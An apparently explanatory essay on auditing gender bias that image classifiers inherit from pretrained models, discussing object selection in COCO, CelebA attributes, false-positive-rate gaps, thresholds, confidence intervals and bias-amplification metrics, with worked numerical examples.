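| Source | Rule | Objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Russakovsky | Most images with both genders | 2, plus 2 in the supplement |
| Jieyu Zhao and colleagues | At least 100 training images with "man" or "woman" | 66 of 80 |
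| Zhao, Andrews and Xiang | More than 100 images with "either group" | 52 of 80 |
| Hall and colleagues | At least 50 images per gender | 408 in Visual Genome |
| Tang and colleagues | All objects, with test images chosen to balance them | 80 of 80 |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues | More than half of respondents see a stereotype | 13 of 80 |

The two similarly worded thresholds of 100 kept different numbers of objects. The list of 52 lacks skateboard, snowboard and baseball bat, which appear with many men, so "either group" must in practice mean both groups. The exact wording of a threshold can decide whether the most male-dominated objects stay in the audit. Hair drier is also missing, although it was among the objects most strongly linked to women in the survey.

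Tang and colleagues selected images rather than dropping objects. An algorithm picked 500 test images of each gender so that every object appeared about equally often with women and men, which reduced men's average share from 65% to 52%. The resulting test set is small and has very few examples of the rarer objects. Picking images by hand can produce even smaller sets. The smallest object set in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) has six images.

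Choosing stereotyped objects by intuition is risky. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues presented errors on knives, forks and spoons, and on keyboards and computer mice, as examples of gender stereotypes. In the later survey, none of the 15 people asked about keyboards saw a stereotype, and only one of the 22 asked about mice did, associating them with women.

An object can satisfy all of these rules even if its label means different things for men and women. Hall and colleagues found halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, labelled as neckties in Visual Genome. A model that recognises only neckties worn with suits will do worse on women in that dataset, much as a model that applies a single age cutoff would do worse on women with CelebA's Young label. Dining table may have a milder version of this problem. Lin and colleagues left desks out of COCO's released categories because they were hard to tell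 apart from dining tables. If men appear at desks more often than women do, a classifier that mistakes desks for dining tables will produce more false positives on men without using gender.

### One object or many at once

Wang and Russakovsky trained each COCO classifier in their main test to recognise a single object, so they could change that object's correlation with gender directly. But Zhao, Andrews and Xiang report that 78.8% of COCO images contain more than one labelled object, and a classifier can learn from combinations. In their example from imSitu, a dataset of people doing things, pictures of unloading show more men, and so do pictures taken indoors. But pictures of unloading indoors show more women, because they are mostly of laundry and dishes.

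They also built a simple test with images of handwritten digits, divided into two arbitrary groups. They turned corner pixels white so that each corner was white equally often in both groups, but one pair of white corners appeared together in one group 80% of the time. The trained models raised this to 92%. Measures based on one corner at a time showed no exaggeration.

On COCO, they repeated training images until each object appeared about equally often with women and men. The gender ratios in the models' predictions still differed from those in the training data, by an average of 5.5 percentage points for single objects and 21.9 when combinations were included. The second figure probably overstates the problem because it includes combinations that occur only once with a gender, whose ratios can vary widely by chance. It also averages the size of each change regardless of direction, so random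 changes don't cancel out.

Still, a correlation level of 50% for dining table does not remove every link to gender. The images of tables with women might also show ovens and cakes, while those with men might show laptops. Balancing all such pairs isn't realistic because 79 objects form 3,081 of them. Bhargava also considers it infeasible to balance every combination of gender and context.

Wang and Russakovsky ran one test with many objects at once. They trained a simple model to guess gender from the list of objects in each image and ranked the images by how well it did. Objects in the top-ranked half of the images fit the usual gender pattern better than those in the bottom half. They then took two pretrained models, one trained to classify gender and one to recognise outdoor parks, and finetuned each model separately on each half. The choice of pretrained model affected bias amplification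 only in the top half.

This agrees with their CelebA finding that pretrained bias matters more when the finetuning data is skewed. But in the skewed half, the difference between the two models was larger with 10,000 images than with 1,000, whereas in CelebA more data had made such differences shrink. They suspect that the data was so skewed that the shortcut kept working. This kind of test is closer to how people use COCO, but it can't tie the bias to any one object, so it works best alongside the single-object tests.

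### Using an object or appearing beside it

A COCO label records that an object, such as a chair, is in the picture, but not whether the person is sitting on it or walking past it. *Describing Common Human Visual Actions in Images* (2015), which added labels for what people in COCO are doing, found that the most frequent action was "be with". Many of those cases involve two people, so the frequency of "be with" doesn't show what share of chairs are unused.

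*REVISE* (2020), a tool for finding biases in image datasets, estimates whether a person is using an object from the distance between them, adjusted for their sizes. Its developers compared these estimates with their own hand labels and found distance an imperfect guide. Tables were difficult because people often sat at one without directly interacting with it.

The difference could affect the score for chair. Someone sitting on a chair hides much of it, so a classifier may learn to treat a seated posture as a sign of a chair. It would then produce false positives for people sitting on sofas and benches. If one gender sits on sofas more often in COCO, the audit would show a gap even when the classifier treats seated women and seated men alike. An auditor can check for this by separating the images without chairs into those of seated people and those of standing people, then comparing women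 with men within each group.

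## Setting up the models and computing a bias score

The auditor next has to decide which models to compare and how to turn their errors into a score. Wang and Russakovsky finetuned several pretrained models on the same images, so that differences between the resulting classifiers come from the pretrained models or chance.

### The comparison models

| Starting model | What it learned before finetuning |
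|---|---|
| Gendered | To tell women from men in CelebA |
| Control (three models) | To recognise hats, bangs or chubbiness in CelebA |
| Scratch | Nothing (its weights are random) |
| TorchVision | To name the objects in ImageNet photographs |
| MoCo and SimCLR | To match altered copies of the same photograph, without human labels |
| Places | To recognise types of scene |

All the models are ResNet-50 networks. For each task, Wang and Russakovsky searched 20 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for the lowest error on validation images, and they reused the settings for similar tasks. They then finetuned every layer and repeated the training five times.

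The Gendered and Control models give the clearest comparison because they have the same architecture, learned from the same collection of faces, and differ mainly in the label they learned to predict. The public models differ in their images, labels and training methods. If MoCo produces a larger gap than Places, a developer knows which one to avoid for that task, but can't tell which of these differences caused it.

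Scratch is trained only on the finetuning images, so it serves as the baseline without pretraining. But with little data it learns the task poorly, and a poor classifier can look fair. For example, a classifier that guesses at random has the same false positive rate for women and men. Wang and Russakovsky therefore report each gap alongside the AUC, which is the probability that a random image with the attribute gets a higher score than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

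The Gendered model is an extreme case because it learned to recognise only gender, and learned this from CelebA itself. Wang and Russakovsky built it to represent a model with severe gendered correlations. If even this model doesn't widen the gap on some task, a milder gender signal in a public model probably won't either. If it does widen the gap, we learn little about how much a typical public model would. The Gendered model also isn't extreme in every respect, since a public model may have learned to associate women with kitchens, which a model trained on cropped faces could not.

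For each attribute, Wang and Russakovsky divide the Gendered model's gap by the largest gap among the three Control models. This is a demanding comparison, but luck can still affect it. If the choice among these four models made no difference, each would have the largest gap about a quarter of the time. The Gendered model would then have the largest gap on about three of the 11 attributes and, if the attributes were independent, on four or more in 29% of such audits. It had the largest gap on four, which is therefore weak evidence by itself. The size of its lead relative to the variation between runs is more informative.

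### Correlation level and salience

Two properties of a task help predict whether gender will work as a shortcut. One is the correlation level, the percentage of images with a given attribute that show women. If 160 of these images show women and 40 show men, the correlation level is 80%. Ramaswamy and colleagues use a similar measure called skew, which is the percentage that show whichever gender is more common. Skew is also 80% in this example. If the numbers were reversed, skew would still be 80%, but the correlation level would be 20%.

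The correlation level only counts people who have the attribute, so it is not the same as a correlation coefficient. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 women and 1,000 men. If 160 women and 40 men have the attribute, guessing "yes" for every woman and "no" for every man is right 56% of the time, compared with 90% for always guessing "no". If 800 women and 200 men have it, the same guess is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing "no". Both attributes have a correlation level of 80%, but gender predicts the second much better. The ordinary correlation coefficient is 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

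The other property is salience, meaning how easily a model learns the attribute compared with gender. To measure it for eyebags, Wang and Russakovsky's method works like this:

1. Build a training set in which half the images show men with eyebags and half show women without them.
2. Train a model to tell the two halves apart. It can do this perfectly by using gender, eyebags or both.
3. Test it on equal numbers of men with eyebags, men without, women with and women without.
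4. Compute the AUC twice on these test images, once for how well the model's scores separate men from women and once for how well they separate faces with and without eyebags. Subtract the second from the first.
5. Repeat with the opposite pairing, so that the training images show women with eyebags and men without them.

A model that had learned only gender would have an AUC of 1 for gender and 0.5 for eyebags. If the AUCs were 0.9 for gender and 0.6 for eyebags, the salience score would be +0.3. In Wang and Russakovsky's notation, a positive score means that gender is easier to learn than the attribute, so a very easy attribute to recognise, such as Eyeglasses, has a negative score.

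Ramaswamy and colleagues devised the original test, using average precision instead of AUC. They counted one attribute as easier than another only if it scored higher with both pairings. Gender was easier to learn than every attribute they tested except eyeglasses and hats, which may help explain why classifiers so often pick it up. The attribute "Young" was harder to learn than most others.

Salience also depends on the labels and the image size. If labellers disagreed about what counts as narrow eyes, the attribute will be hard for a model to learn even if the eyes are clearly visible. Small earrings may be harder to detect in Ramaswamy and colleagues' 64-by-64-pixel images than in Wang and Russakovsky's 224-by-224 ones.

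For COCO, Wang and Russakovsky changed salience directly. They blurred all the objects in one version of the dataset, which made gender relatively easier to detect, and all the people in another.

### The difference in false positive rates

The main score in the audit is the FPR difference, the false positive rate on images of women minus the rate on images of men. A positive score means more false alarms on women, and a negative score means more on men. Suppose a test set produces these results for some object:

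| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With the object | 160 | 40 |
| Without the object | 840 | 960 |
| False positives | 84 | 48 |
| False positive rate | 84 ÷ 840 = 10% | 48 ÷ 960 = 5% |

The FPR difference is 10% − 5% = 5 percentage points. The rates must be based on images without the object. Dividing by all 1,000 images would give 8.4% and 4.8%, a gap of only 3.6 points.

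Another sample of test images would give a slightly different score. If *p* is a group's false positive rate and *n* its number of images without the object, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂)

This comes to about 2.5 points in the example, so the interval runs from 2.5 to 7.5. Smaller test sets with the same rates give much wider intervals:

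| Test images | False positives (women, men) | FPR difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 84, 48 | 5 points | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| 500 | 21, 12 | 5 points | 0.1 to 9.9 |
| 200 | about 8, 5 | 5 points | −2.8 to 12.8 |

The formula becomes unreliable when the counts are small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of formula only when each group has at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian method, which simulates many pairs of rates that could plausibly have produced the counts and takes the middle 95% of the differences. The two smaller test sets in the table would need this method if the same cutoff applied to false positives.

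*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, shows how uncertain a rate can be for a small group. For 42 people of unknown gender, one model had a false positive rate of 12.5%, with an interval from 0% to 27%. The published rates imply three false positives among 24 people.

Detecting small gaps requires large test sets. If both rates are near 10%, reducing the margin of error to one point takes about 6,900 images without the object for each gender. COCO's training set has only about 5,600 images of women with caption-derived gender labels, so COCO alone isn't enough to determine whether a one-point gap is real.

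Comparing two models is somewhat easier if both classify the same test images, because an unusual set of images tends to affect both scores in the same way. The auditor can repeatedly draw random samples from the test set, with replacement, and compute the difference between the two models' gaps each time. This procedure, called bootstrapping, gives a confidence interval for the difference.

### How the threshold changes the score

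A classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each image, and a threshold sets how high the score must be to count as a "yes". Wang and Russakovsky choose the threshold so that the classifier flags as many images as actually contain the object. They call this threshold "well-calibrated", though calibration usually means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

In the example, 200 of the 2,000 images contain the object, so the classifier must flag 200. Since 132 of these are false positives, the other 68 are correct. Other thresholds might give these results for the same classifier:

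| Threshold | Images flagged | False positives, women | False positives, men | FPR difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 42 (5.0%) | 14 (1.5%) | 3.5 points |
| Matched to the true share | 200 | 84 (10.0%) | 48 (5.0%) | 5.0 points |
| Lenient | 400 | 168 (20.0%) | 120 (12.5%) | 7.5 points |

With the same model and images, the gap more than doubles from the strict threshold to the lenient one, while the ratio between the two rates falls from 3.4 to 1.6. A threshold that flags everything or nothing gives a gap of zero.

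Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found in *Directional Bias Amplification* that the choice of threshold had a large effect on measured bias in real data. They re-examined COCO predictions from the 2017 study that introduced the caption rule. The model had predicted "man" for 75.6% of images, but only 71.2% were labeled "man". Adjusting the threshold to match the labeled share reduced measured bias amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, while the 2017 study's own correction method had reduced it only to 0.021.

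The matching rule is sensible because it stops one model from looking fairer just by flagging fewer images. However, it only matches the total for both genders, so the classifier can still flag too many women and too few men, or the reverse. The resulting threshold may also differ from the one a developer uses in practice. Ramaswamy and colleagues tried other rules, including one that maximised the F1 score, and their findings stayed the same although the values changed.

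### What the other metrics measure

To compare metrics on the same predictions, suppose that the 68 correct detections in the example are 60 images of women and 8 of men. The classifier then misses 100 of the 160 women with the object and 32 of the 40 men:

| Metric | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FPR difference | Are false alarms more common on women? | 10% − 5% = +5 points |
| False negative rate difference | Are misses more common on women? | 62.5% − 80% = −17.5 points |
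| Undirected bias amplification | Are women a larger share of the flagged images than of the images with the object? | 72% − 80% = −8 points |
| Directional bias amplification, from gender to object | Do the predictions widen the gap in how often women and men have the object? | −1.6 points |

The FPR difference alone suggests that the classifier over-associates the object with women. Bias amplification suggests the opposite, because the classifier flags 144 women when 160 have the object, and 56 men when only 40 do. Both results are correct because women without the object are falsely flagged at a higher rate than men without it, but the classifier misses so many women with the object that it flags too few women overall.

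To calculate the undirected version, an auditor takes women's share of the flagged images and subtracts their share of the images that contain the object. The original method also uses the model's gender predictions, which the example assumes are correct. The metric measures only groups that make up more than half of the images with the object, so it can pick the wrong group when the dataset has more men. In COCO, men appear in about 71% of all images but only 56% of oven images, so ovens are disproportionately associated with women. The metric treats ovens as associated with men because 56% is more than half. When the model strengthened the link between ovens and women, the metric recorded a 10-point decrease in bias.

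The directional version compares the object's frequency among women and men with what it would be if gender and the object were unrelated. In the example, the object is more common among women, so amplification would mean flagging more women than actually have it and fewer men than actually have it. The classifier flags 14.4% of the women instead of 16%, and 5.6% of the men instead of 4%. Each change weakens the link by 1.6 points, so the average is also a 1.6-point reduction.

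This metric also separates the effect of gender on object predictions from the effect of objects on gender predictions. The 2017 study reported that its model exaggerated the link between keyboards and men. *Directional Bias Amplification* traces this to the gender predictions. The model detected too few keyboards in images of men, but it predicted "man" for 78% of keyboard images when the true figure was 70%. Wang and Russakovsky's finetuned chair classifier doesn't predict gender, so only the effect of gender on object predictions applies.

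Amplification metrics can miss bias when gender and the object are balanced. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, point out that the directional metric is zero in this case because there is no existing link to amplify. A classifier could still flag more women than men because of something unlabelled, such as hairnets in cooking scenes. They propose training a second model to predict the classifier's outputs from gender, then comparing how well it does with how well gender predicts the true labels. The FPR difference also works on balanced data and is simpler.

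Ramaswamy and colleagues also use a metric that needs no threshold. They draw a smoothed histogram of the classifier's scores for women and another for men, then compare the two using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They do this separately for images with and without the attribute. Suppose a classifier that detects glasses gives most women without glasses a score around 0.1 and most men without glasses a score around 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 may produce no false positives in either group, but the divergence would reveal the gap. If a developer later lowered the threshold to 0.2, the classifier would wrongly label many men as wearing glasses. However, a divergence of 1.1, say, doesn't translate into a number of errors or show which group is worse off.

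These metrics also conflict in real audits. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared their own method with adversarial training, which penalises a model if another model can infer gender from its features. Their method had a smaller gap in false negatives (16.7 points against 23.9) and less bias amplification (0.5 against 1.5), but adversarial training had lower divergence (0.6 against 1.0). The error bars for divergence overlap. In 2021, Wang and Russakovsky found a sharper conflict in COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Bias amplification between two racial groups was close to zero at almost every threshold, but their false positive rates differed widely at all realistic thresholds.

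The difference in false positive rates is a reasonable main score for this audit because it measures a specific mistake that people experience. An auditor should also report the false negative rates, since they come from the same predictions and can reverse the impression the false positive rates give.

### Variation between runs, test images and tasks

The 2.5-point margin in the worked example reflects only the choice of test images. Repeating the finetuning would also change the score, because it involves random choices, such as the order of the training images.

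Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained 50 versions of a small network to predict people's income. Overall performance barely changed between runs, but the gap in errors between women and men varied widely. Most of this variation came from the order of the training data, and it fell sharply when they fixed the order and changed only the starting weights. They also studied CelebA's Smiling attribute. For auditors who can't do many training runs, they suggest measuring how much the gap changes between later passes through the data in a single run.

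*Directional Bias Amplification* reports a similar problem with CelebA's Big Nose and Young attributes. Wang and Russakovsky finetuned three network architectures five times each. The architectures ranked consistently on average precision, but the intervals for FPR difference and bias amplification overlapped too much to tell which was fairest. They also found that 25 of 48 recent fairness papers gave a fairness result without error bars.

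Five runs help, but the interval can be misleading. Suppose that five runs on the same test images give gaps of 3.8, 4.4, 5.1, 5.6 and 6.1 points. The average is 5.0, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 points either way. This is less than half the margin from the test images, which the interval excludes because all five runs share the same images. Treating the two sources of error as independent gives a combined margin of about 2.7 points. The five-run interval also describes the average run, whereas a developer releases one model. A sixth run on the same test set could plausibly have a gap anywhere from 2.2 to 7.8 points.

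Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much models differ between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that fully trained image classifiers vary noticeably in accuracy on a particular test set, but hardly at all in their expected accuracy on new images. Different runs get different borderline images wrong, and these differences mostly average out. This finding is about overall accuracy, and the gap between groups can follow a different pattern.

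*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) tested this with speech recognition. Enlarging a test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the interval for the ratio between the worst and best accent groups' error rates nine times narrower. The variation between training runs barely changed, so the runs did differ in how they treated the groups. The models were tested on speech unlike their finetuning data, which probably increased the variation. Overall accuracy explained most of the variation for accents. An image auditor can do a simpler version of this test by splitting the test images in half. If the runs with the largest gaps in one half also tend to have the largest gaps in the other, the models differ. If not, the variation probably comes from the test images.

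The finetuning images are another random sample. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) notes that intervals for one fixed model leave out the uncertainty that comes from its training data. If all five runs use the same 1,024 portraits, their interval has the same limitation. In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) describe a nested bootstrap that includes this uncertainty. It repeatedly resamples the data, splits it into training and validation sets, resamples the training set, and fits a new model each time. With 20 outer and 20 inner samples, an auditor would have to finetune 400 models per task. Drawing a new set of portraits for each of the five runs would take much less computation and capture some of the same uncertainty.

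None of these intervals includes the uncertainty from the choice of attributes. The Gendered model widened the gap on four of 11 tasks, or 36%. Even if those 11 were a random sample from a large pool of possible tasks, the 95% interval for the share in the whole pool would run from about 15% to 65%. They weren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Auditors can also create almost any impression of a model's bias by trying many tasks, thresholds and metrics and reporting the most convenient result. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a paper on the reproducibility of fairness audits, cites an analysis in which such choices gave one model very different fairness scores. Auditors can guard against this by fixing the main task, metric and threshold rule before they see any results. Ginjala and colleagues fixed their main comparison and its metric in advance.

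## How the findings change with the attribute or object

In Wang and Russakovsky's audit, the effect of starting from a biased pretrained model depended on the attribute. With 1,024 finetuning images, the Gendered model led to a larger gap in false positives than all three Control models on Wearing Earrings, Brown Hair, Blond Hair and Bags Under Eyes. On the other seven attributes, at least one Control model led to an equal or larger gap.

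An auditor who tested only Eyeglasses, one of the seven, would conclude that developers can safely build on a model trained solely to tell women from men, while one who tested only Bags Under Eyes, which showed the most bias of the four, would tell them to avoid it. Neither could have predicted this from the gender skew in the data, because men make up 80% of the people with glasses in CelebA and 71% of those with eyebags, which makes glasses look like the riskier task.

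Testing two or three attributes can still miss all four affected ones. With attributes picked at random from the 11, this would happen 38% of the time for an auditor who tested two and 21% of the time for one who tested three. An auditor would have to test five to bring the risk below 5%.

### Correlation, salience and the amount of data

Wang and Russakovsky fitted a regression to 22 observations to find out why some attributes inherit bias. They measured each attribute twice, once at its natural correlation level and once after selecting images to set that level to 80%. The regression gives each attribute its own baseline because its two measurements are not independent.

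| Predictor | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation level | 2.19 | 0.53 to 3.85 |
| Salience | 1.30 | 0.27 to 2.34 |

Bias in the pretrained model matters more when gender is a better predictor of the attribute, and when gender is easier to learn than the attribute. This explains why it matters more for eyebags, which are harder to learn than gender, than for glasses, which are easier.

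The sizes of the effects are very uncertain. If the correlation level runs from 0 to 1, raising it by 10 percentage points adds about 0.22 to the outcome, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.39. Wang and Russakovsky do not give the outcome's units, so readers cannot convert these numbers into false positives.

The evidence that correlation level affects the findings is stronger than the evidence that salience does, because the researchers changed the correlation level while keeping the attribute the same. They could not do this for salience in CelebA, so other differences between easy and hard attributes, such as rarity or label quality, could explain its apparent effect.

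Gray Hair does not fit the pattern. Men make up 86% of the people with grey hair, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found gender easier to learn than grey hair, so the regression would predict inherited bias, yet Gray Hair is one of the seven. This may be due to chance, because only about 4% of the portraits show grey hair. A random set of 1,024 would contain about 43 examples, about six of them women.

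The findings also depend on the amount of finetuning data. Wang and Russakovsky repeated the test for earrings and eyebags with sets ranging from 16 images to the full training set. The Gendered and Control models reached the same gap at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eyebags. With the full set, even the Scratch model had about the same accuracy and bias as the other two.

When the gaps converge, the choice of starting model no longer affects their size, but the bias may remain. For example, if most people with eyebags in the finetuning data are men, all three classifiers can end up with the same gap.

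The result for earrings is puzzling because the starting model seems to stop mattering at 512 images, yet earrings are among the four attributes it affects at 1,024. The two tests use different Control models, but that doesn't explain the conflict. The count of four compares the Gendered model with the most biased Control model, so if the Gendered model's gap is larger than that model's, it is larger than the other Control models' gaps too. Most likely, the difference at 1,024 images was small enough for Wang and Russakovsky to treat the two curves as having met. Earrings would then be a borderline case, leaving three clear ones.

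They attribute the earlier convergence for earrings to earrings being easier to learn and having a lower correlation level than eyebags. But the counts published by Ramaswamy and colleagues show that earrings are more strongly associated with gender. Women make up 97% of the people with earrings, while men make up 71% of those with eyebags. The ordinary correlation coefficient is also higher for earrings (about 0.38) than for eyebags (about 0.30). Ease of learning may still explain the difference in convergence.

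### Inherited bias or noisy labels

The affected attributes also tend to have inconsistent labels. Neither Wang and Russakovsky nor Wu and colleagues compared the two, but their published results make it possible. The scores below show how often CelebA's labels differ between copies of the same photograph, relative to chance:

| Larger gap with the Gendered model | Inconsistency score | No larger gap | Inconsistency score |
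|---|---|---|---|
| Bags Under Eyes | 0.230 | Narrow Eyes | 0.265 |
| Brown Hair | 0.226 | Black Hair | 0.144 |
| Wearing Earrings | 0.204 | High Cheekbones | 0.136 |
| Blond Hair | 0.083 | Gray Hair | 0.096 |
| | | Smiling | 0.077 |
| | | Mouth Slightly Open | 0.070 |
| | | Eyeglasses | 0.022 |

Three of the four affected attributes score above 0.2, compared with one of the other seven. This is suggestive at most, because four attributes picked at random from the 11 would include at least three scoring above 0.2 about 9% of the time. The result also depends on the cutoff, because earrings score only just above it. With a cutoff of 0.21, only two of the four would score above it, compared with one of the other seven, and a random four would include at least two such attributes more than a quarter of the time.

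Another test by Wu and colleagues shows no such pattern. When two people labelled the same 1,000 faces, they disagreed on an average of 180 faces for the four affected attributes and 191 for the other seven. The two attributes with the most disagreements, High Cheekbones and Narrow Eyes, are both among the other seven.

Even if the pattern is real, it would be hard to tell whether noisy labels or low salience caused it, because the salience test uses the same labels. Suppose a model detects both gender and eyebags perfectly. Its AUC is 1 for each, so the salience score is 0. If labellers gave the wrong eyebag label to 10% of the test faces with eyebags and 10% of those without, the AUC for eyebags would fall to 0.9 and the salience score would rise to +0.1, even though eyebags are no harder to see. The gender labels have few such errors, since they differ in only 12 of the 5,068 pairs of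 copies.

Noisy labels could also increase a classifier's reliance on gender. If the eyebags labels are often wrong, learning what eyebags look like is less helpful for predicting them, and the gender shortcut becomes more useful by comparison.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could flip a random 10% or 20% of the finetuning labels for Eyeglasses, an attribute with very consistent labels. If the Gendered model then led to a larger gap than the Control models on correctly labelled test images, label noise alone would be enough to make an attribute susceptible. Separately, they could blur the area around the eyes, which would make glasses harder to see without adding label errors.

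### Changing the finetuning data

The finetuning data can have a much larger effect than the choice of pretrained model. For the eyebag classifier built from MoCo, Wang and Russakovsky kept the test set at a correlation level of 20% and changed only the finetuning portraits. They either sampled new portraits or gave the existing ones different weights:

| Correlation level in finetuning | New portraits: AUC | New portraits: FPR difference | Reweighted: AUC | Reweighted: FPR difference |
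|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A negative difference means more false positives on men. The first step, from 20% to 30%, removed about 40% of the gap with new portraits and did not lower the AUC. The next step removed most of the remaining gap but lowered the AUC by 0.03.

Raising women's share of the portraits with eyebags by 10 percentage points greatly weakens the shortcut. At 20%, men outnumber women four to one in these portraits. The ratio falls to 2.3 to one at 30% and 1.5 to one at 40%. If 200 of the 1,024 portraits showed eyebags, each step would mean replacing 20 men with eyebags with 20 women with eyebags.

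MoCo contributed to the original 46-point gap by making the classifier more susceptible to a skew already in the finetuning data. It cannot have caused most of the gap on its own, because the same MoCo weights led to a gap of only 5 points after finetuning on less skewed portraits.

Wang and Russakovsky ran the same experiment on all four affected attributes. For Brown Hair, they skewed the finetuning data towards men, although women make up 69% of the brown-haired people in CelebA. For each attribute, at least one correlation level reduced the gap and kept most of the performance. With only 128 finetuning images, they needed larger changes to the data.

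To copy this approach, a developer needs to know which way the data is skewed and to have gender labels to correct the skew. The developer should also choose the correlation level on validation images and confirm the result on separate test images, because picking the best of 11 levels after seeing the test results makes the improvement look larger than it is.

### Why the differences in COCO are so small

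For chairs, the classifier built from MoCo had an FPR difference of −0.015, and the one built from Places had −0.024. The MoCo classifier's gap for eyebags is about 30 times its gap for chairs.

COCO's noisier gender cues and more varied pictures, which Wang and Russakovsky blame for its less regular trends, are probably part of the reason. But much of the difference in size could come from how common the task label is, because their threshold gives a classifier for a rare object few chances to produce false positives. Here are two invented classifiers, each tested on 1,000 women and 1,000 men at a correlation level of 20%. A quarter of the flags are wrong in both cases, and 60% of the wrong flags are on men:

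| | Common attribute | Rarer object |
|---|---|---|
| Images with it | 800 (160 women, 640 men) | 200 (40 women, 160 men) |
| Images without it | 840 women, 360 men | 960 women, 840 men |
| False positives | 80 women, 120 men | 20 women, 30 men |
| False positive rates | 9.5% and 33.3% | 2.1% and 3.6% |
| FPR difference | −23.8 points | −1.5 points |

The two classifiers make the same proportion of mistakes, split between women and men in the same way, but the gap in false positive rates between women and men is 16 times as large for one as for the other. Most of this difference arises because the false positive rate is calculated only over people without the attribute. When an attribute is common and most people who have it are men, few men lack it, so a modest number of errors gives men a very high false positive rate.

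Wang and Russakovsky do not say how many of their test images showed eyebags or chairs, but eyebags must have been common. If only 20% of the test portraits had shown them, a 46-point gap would require at least 78% of the classifier's flags to be wrong, which is implausible with an AUC of 0.88. They do say that object labels are sparse in COCO. The raw scores therefore don't show that chair classifiers rely on gender 30 times less than eyebag classifiers do.

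Other differences between the experiments probably matter less. The COCO classifiers had 5,000 finetuning images instead of 1,024. Images that don't clearly show one gender may also have reduced the measured gap, but a 46-point gap reduced by a third would still be 31 points.

Irregular trends are expected with gaps this small. MoCo and Places differ by 0.9 points on chairs, and random variation between test sets can easily exceed that. When Wang and Russakovsky finetuned Places at a correlation level of 40% instead of 20%, the FPR difference improved to −0.002 and the AUC stayed at 0.84. The direction of this change makes sense, but when gaps are only one or two points, at least one of 11 settings is likely to be near zero by chance.

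The chair and dining table tests also used only Scratch and the public models, so they don't show whether a gender-trained model would be more biased. Wang and Russakovsky's test on the two halves of COCO did compare a gender-trained model with a park-trained one, but it measured bias amplification instead of the FPR difference.

In the more skewed half, more finetuning data widened the difference between the two models. Blurring the objects also produced a difference between the models, but that one shrank with more data. More data therefore doesn't reliably remove a pretrained bias. The first difference may have widened because the skew kept the shortcut useful, as Wang and Russakovsky suspect, or because the classifiers had to recognise many objects at once and learned too little from 1,000 images for the difference to show.

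### Gender bias that survived balanced finetuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that gender bias can survive finetuning even when the finetuning data is balanced. They trained models to tell young faces from old ones in CelebA, then finetuned them for the same task on different CelebA images:

| Image set | Young women | Young men | Old women | Old men |
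|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased pretraining | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Unbiased pretraining | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Finetuning, women only | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Finetuning, 80% women | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Finetuning, equal numbers | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

In all three finetuning sets, half of the people of each gender are young, so knowing a person's gender doesn't help predict the label. But the classifiers built from the biased model still tended to predict "old" for men and "young" for women. With every finetuning set, their accuracy depended more on gender than the accuracy of classifiers built from the unbiased model did.

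Wang and Russakovsky's frozen-layer explanation fits another experiment in Salman and colleagues' paper, in which they added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet. This made the pretrained model associate the square with dogs. They then finetuned the model on data in which the square appeared equally often in every class. The bias disappeared when they updated the whole network, but not when they trained only the last layer.

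How much of the network was trained doesn't explain the CelebA result, because Salman and colleagues report that the gender bias persisted both when they trained only the last layer and when they finetuned the whole network. A shortage of data doesn't explain it either, because they used 10,000 finetuning images, and the starting model stopped making a difference for the eyebags attribute at around 4,096.

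The women-only set is the easiest case to explain. Salman and colleagues use a simple linear classifier to show why a bias can survive. If *w* is the list of weights and *x* the list of an image's features, each training step changes *w* by a multiple of *x*:

change in *w* = −(learning rate) × (prediction − label) × *x*

If a feature is zero in every finetuning image, finetuning doesn't change its weight. Suppose the pretrained model associates beards with "old". If the finetuning set contains only women, none of whom has a beard, finetuning doesn't correct this association, and the classifier still applies it to men.

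The same effect occurred with objects in COCO. A model was pretrained on pictures in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, then finetuned on 485 dogs and 485 cats without any people. It was still more likely to predict "dog" when a person was present, even when finetuning updated every layer.

This argument can't explain why the bias survived in the sets that included men. It may have survived because the pretraining and finetuning tasks were the same. The biased model had already learned to predict age partly from gender, while Wang and Russakovsky's Gendered model had never learned to predict eyebags or hair colour. Finetuning may change a model less when it can already do the task fairly well.

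The choice of attribute may also matter. Young is harder to learn than most other attributes, which should make inherited bias more likely according to Wang and Russakovsky's regression. They excluded Young and other gender-dependent attributes from their own audit.

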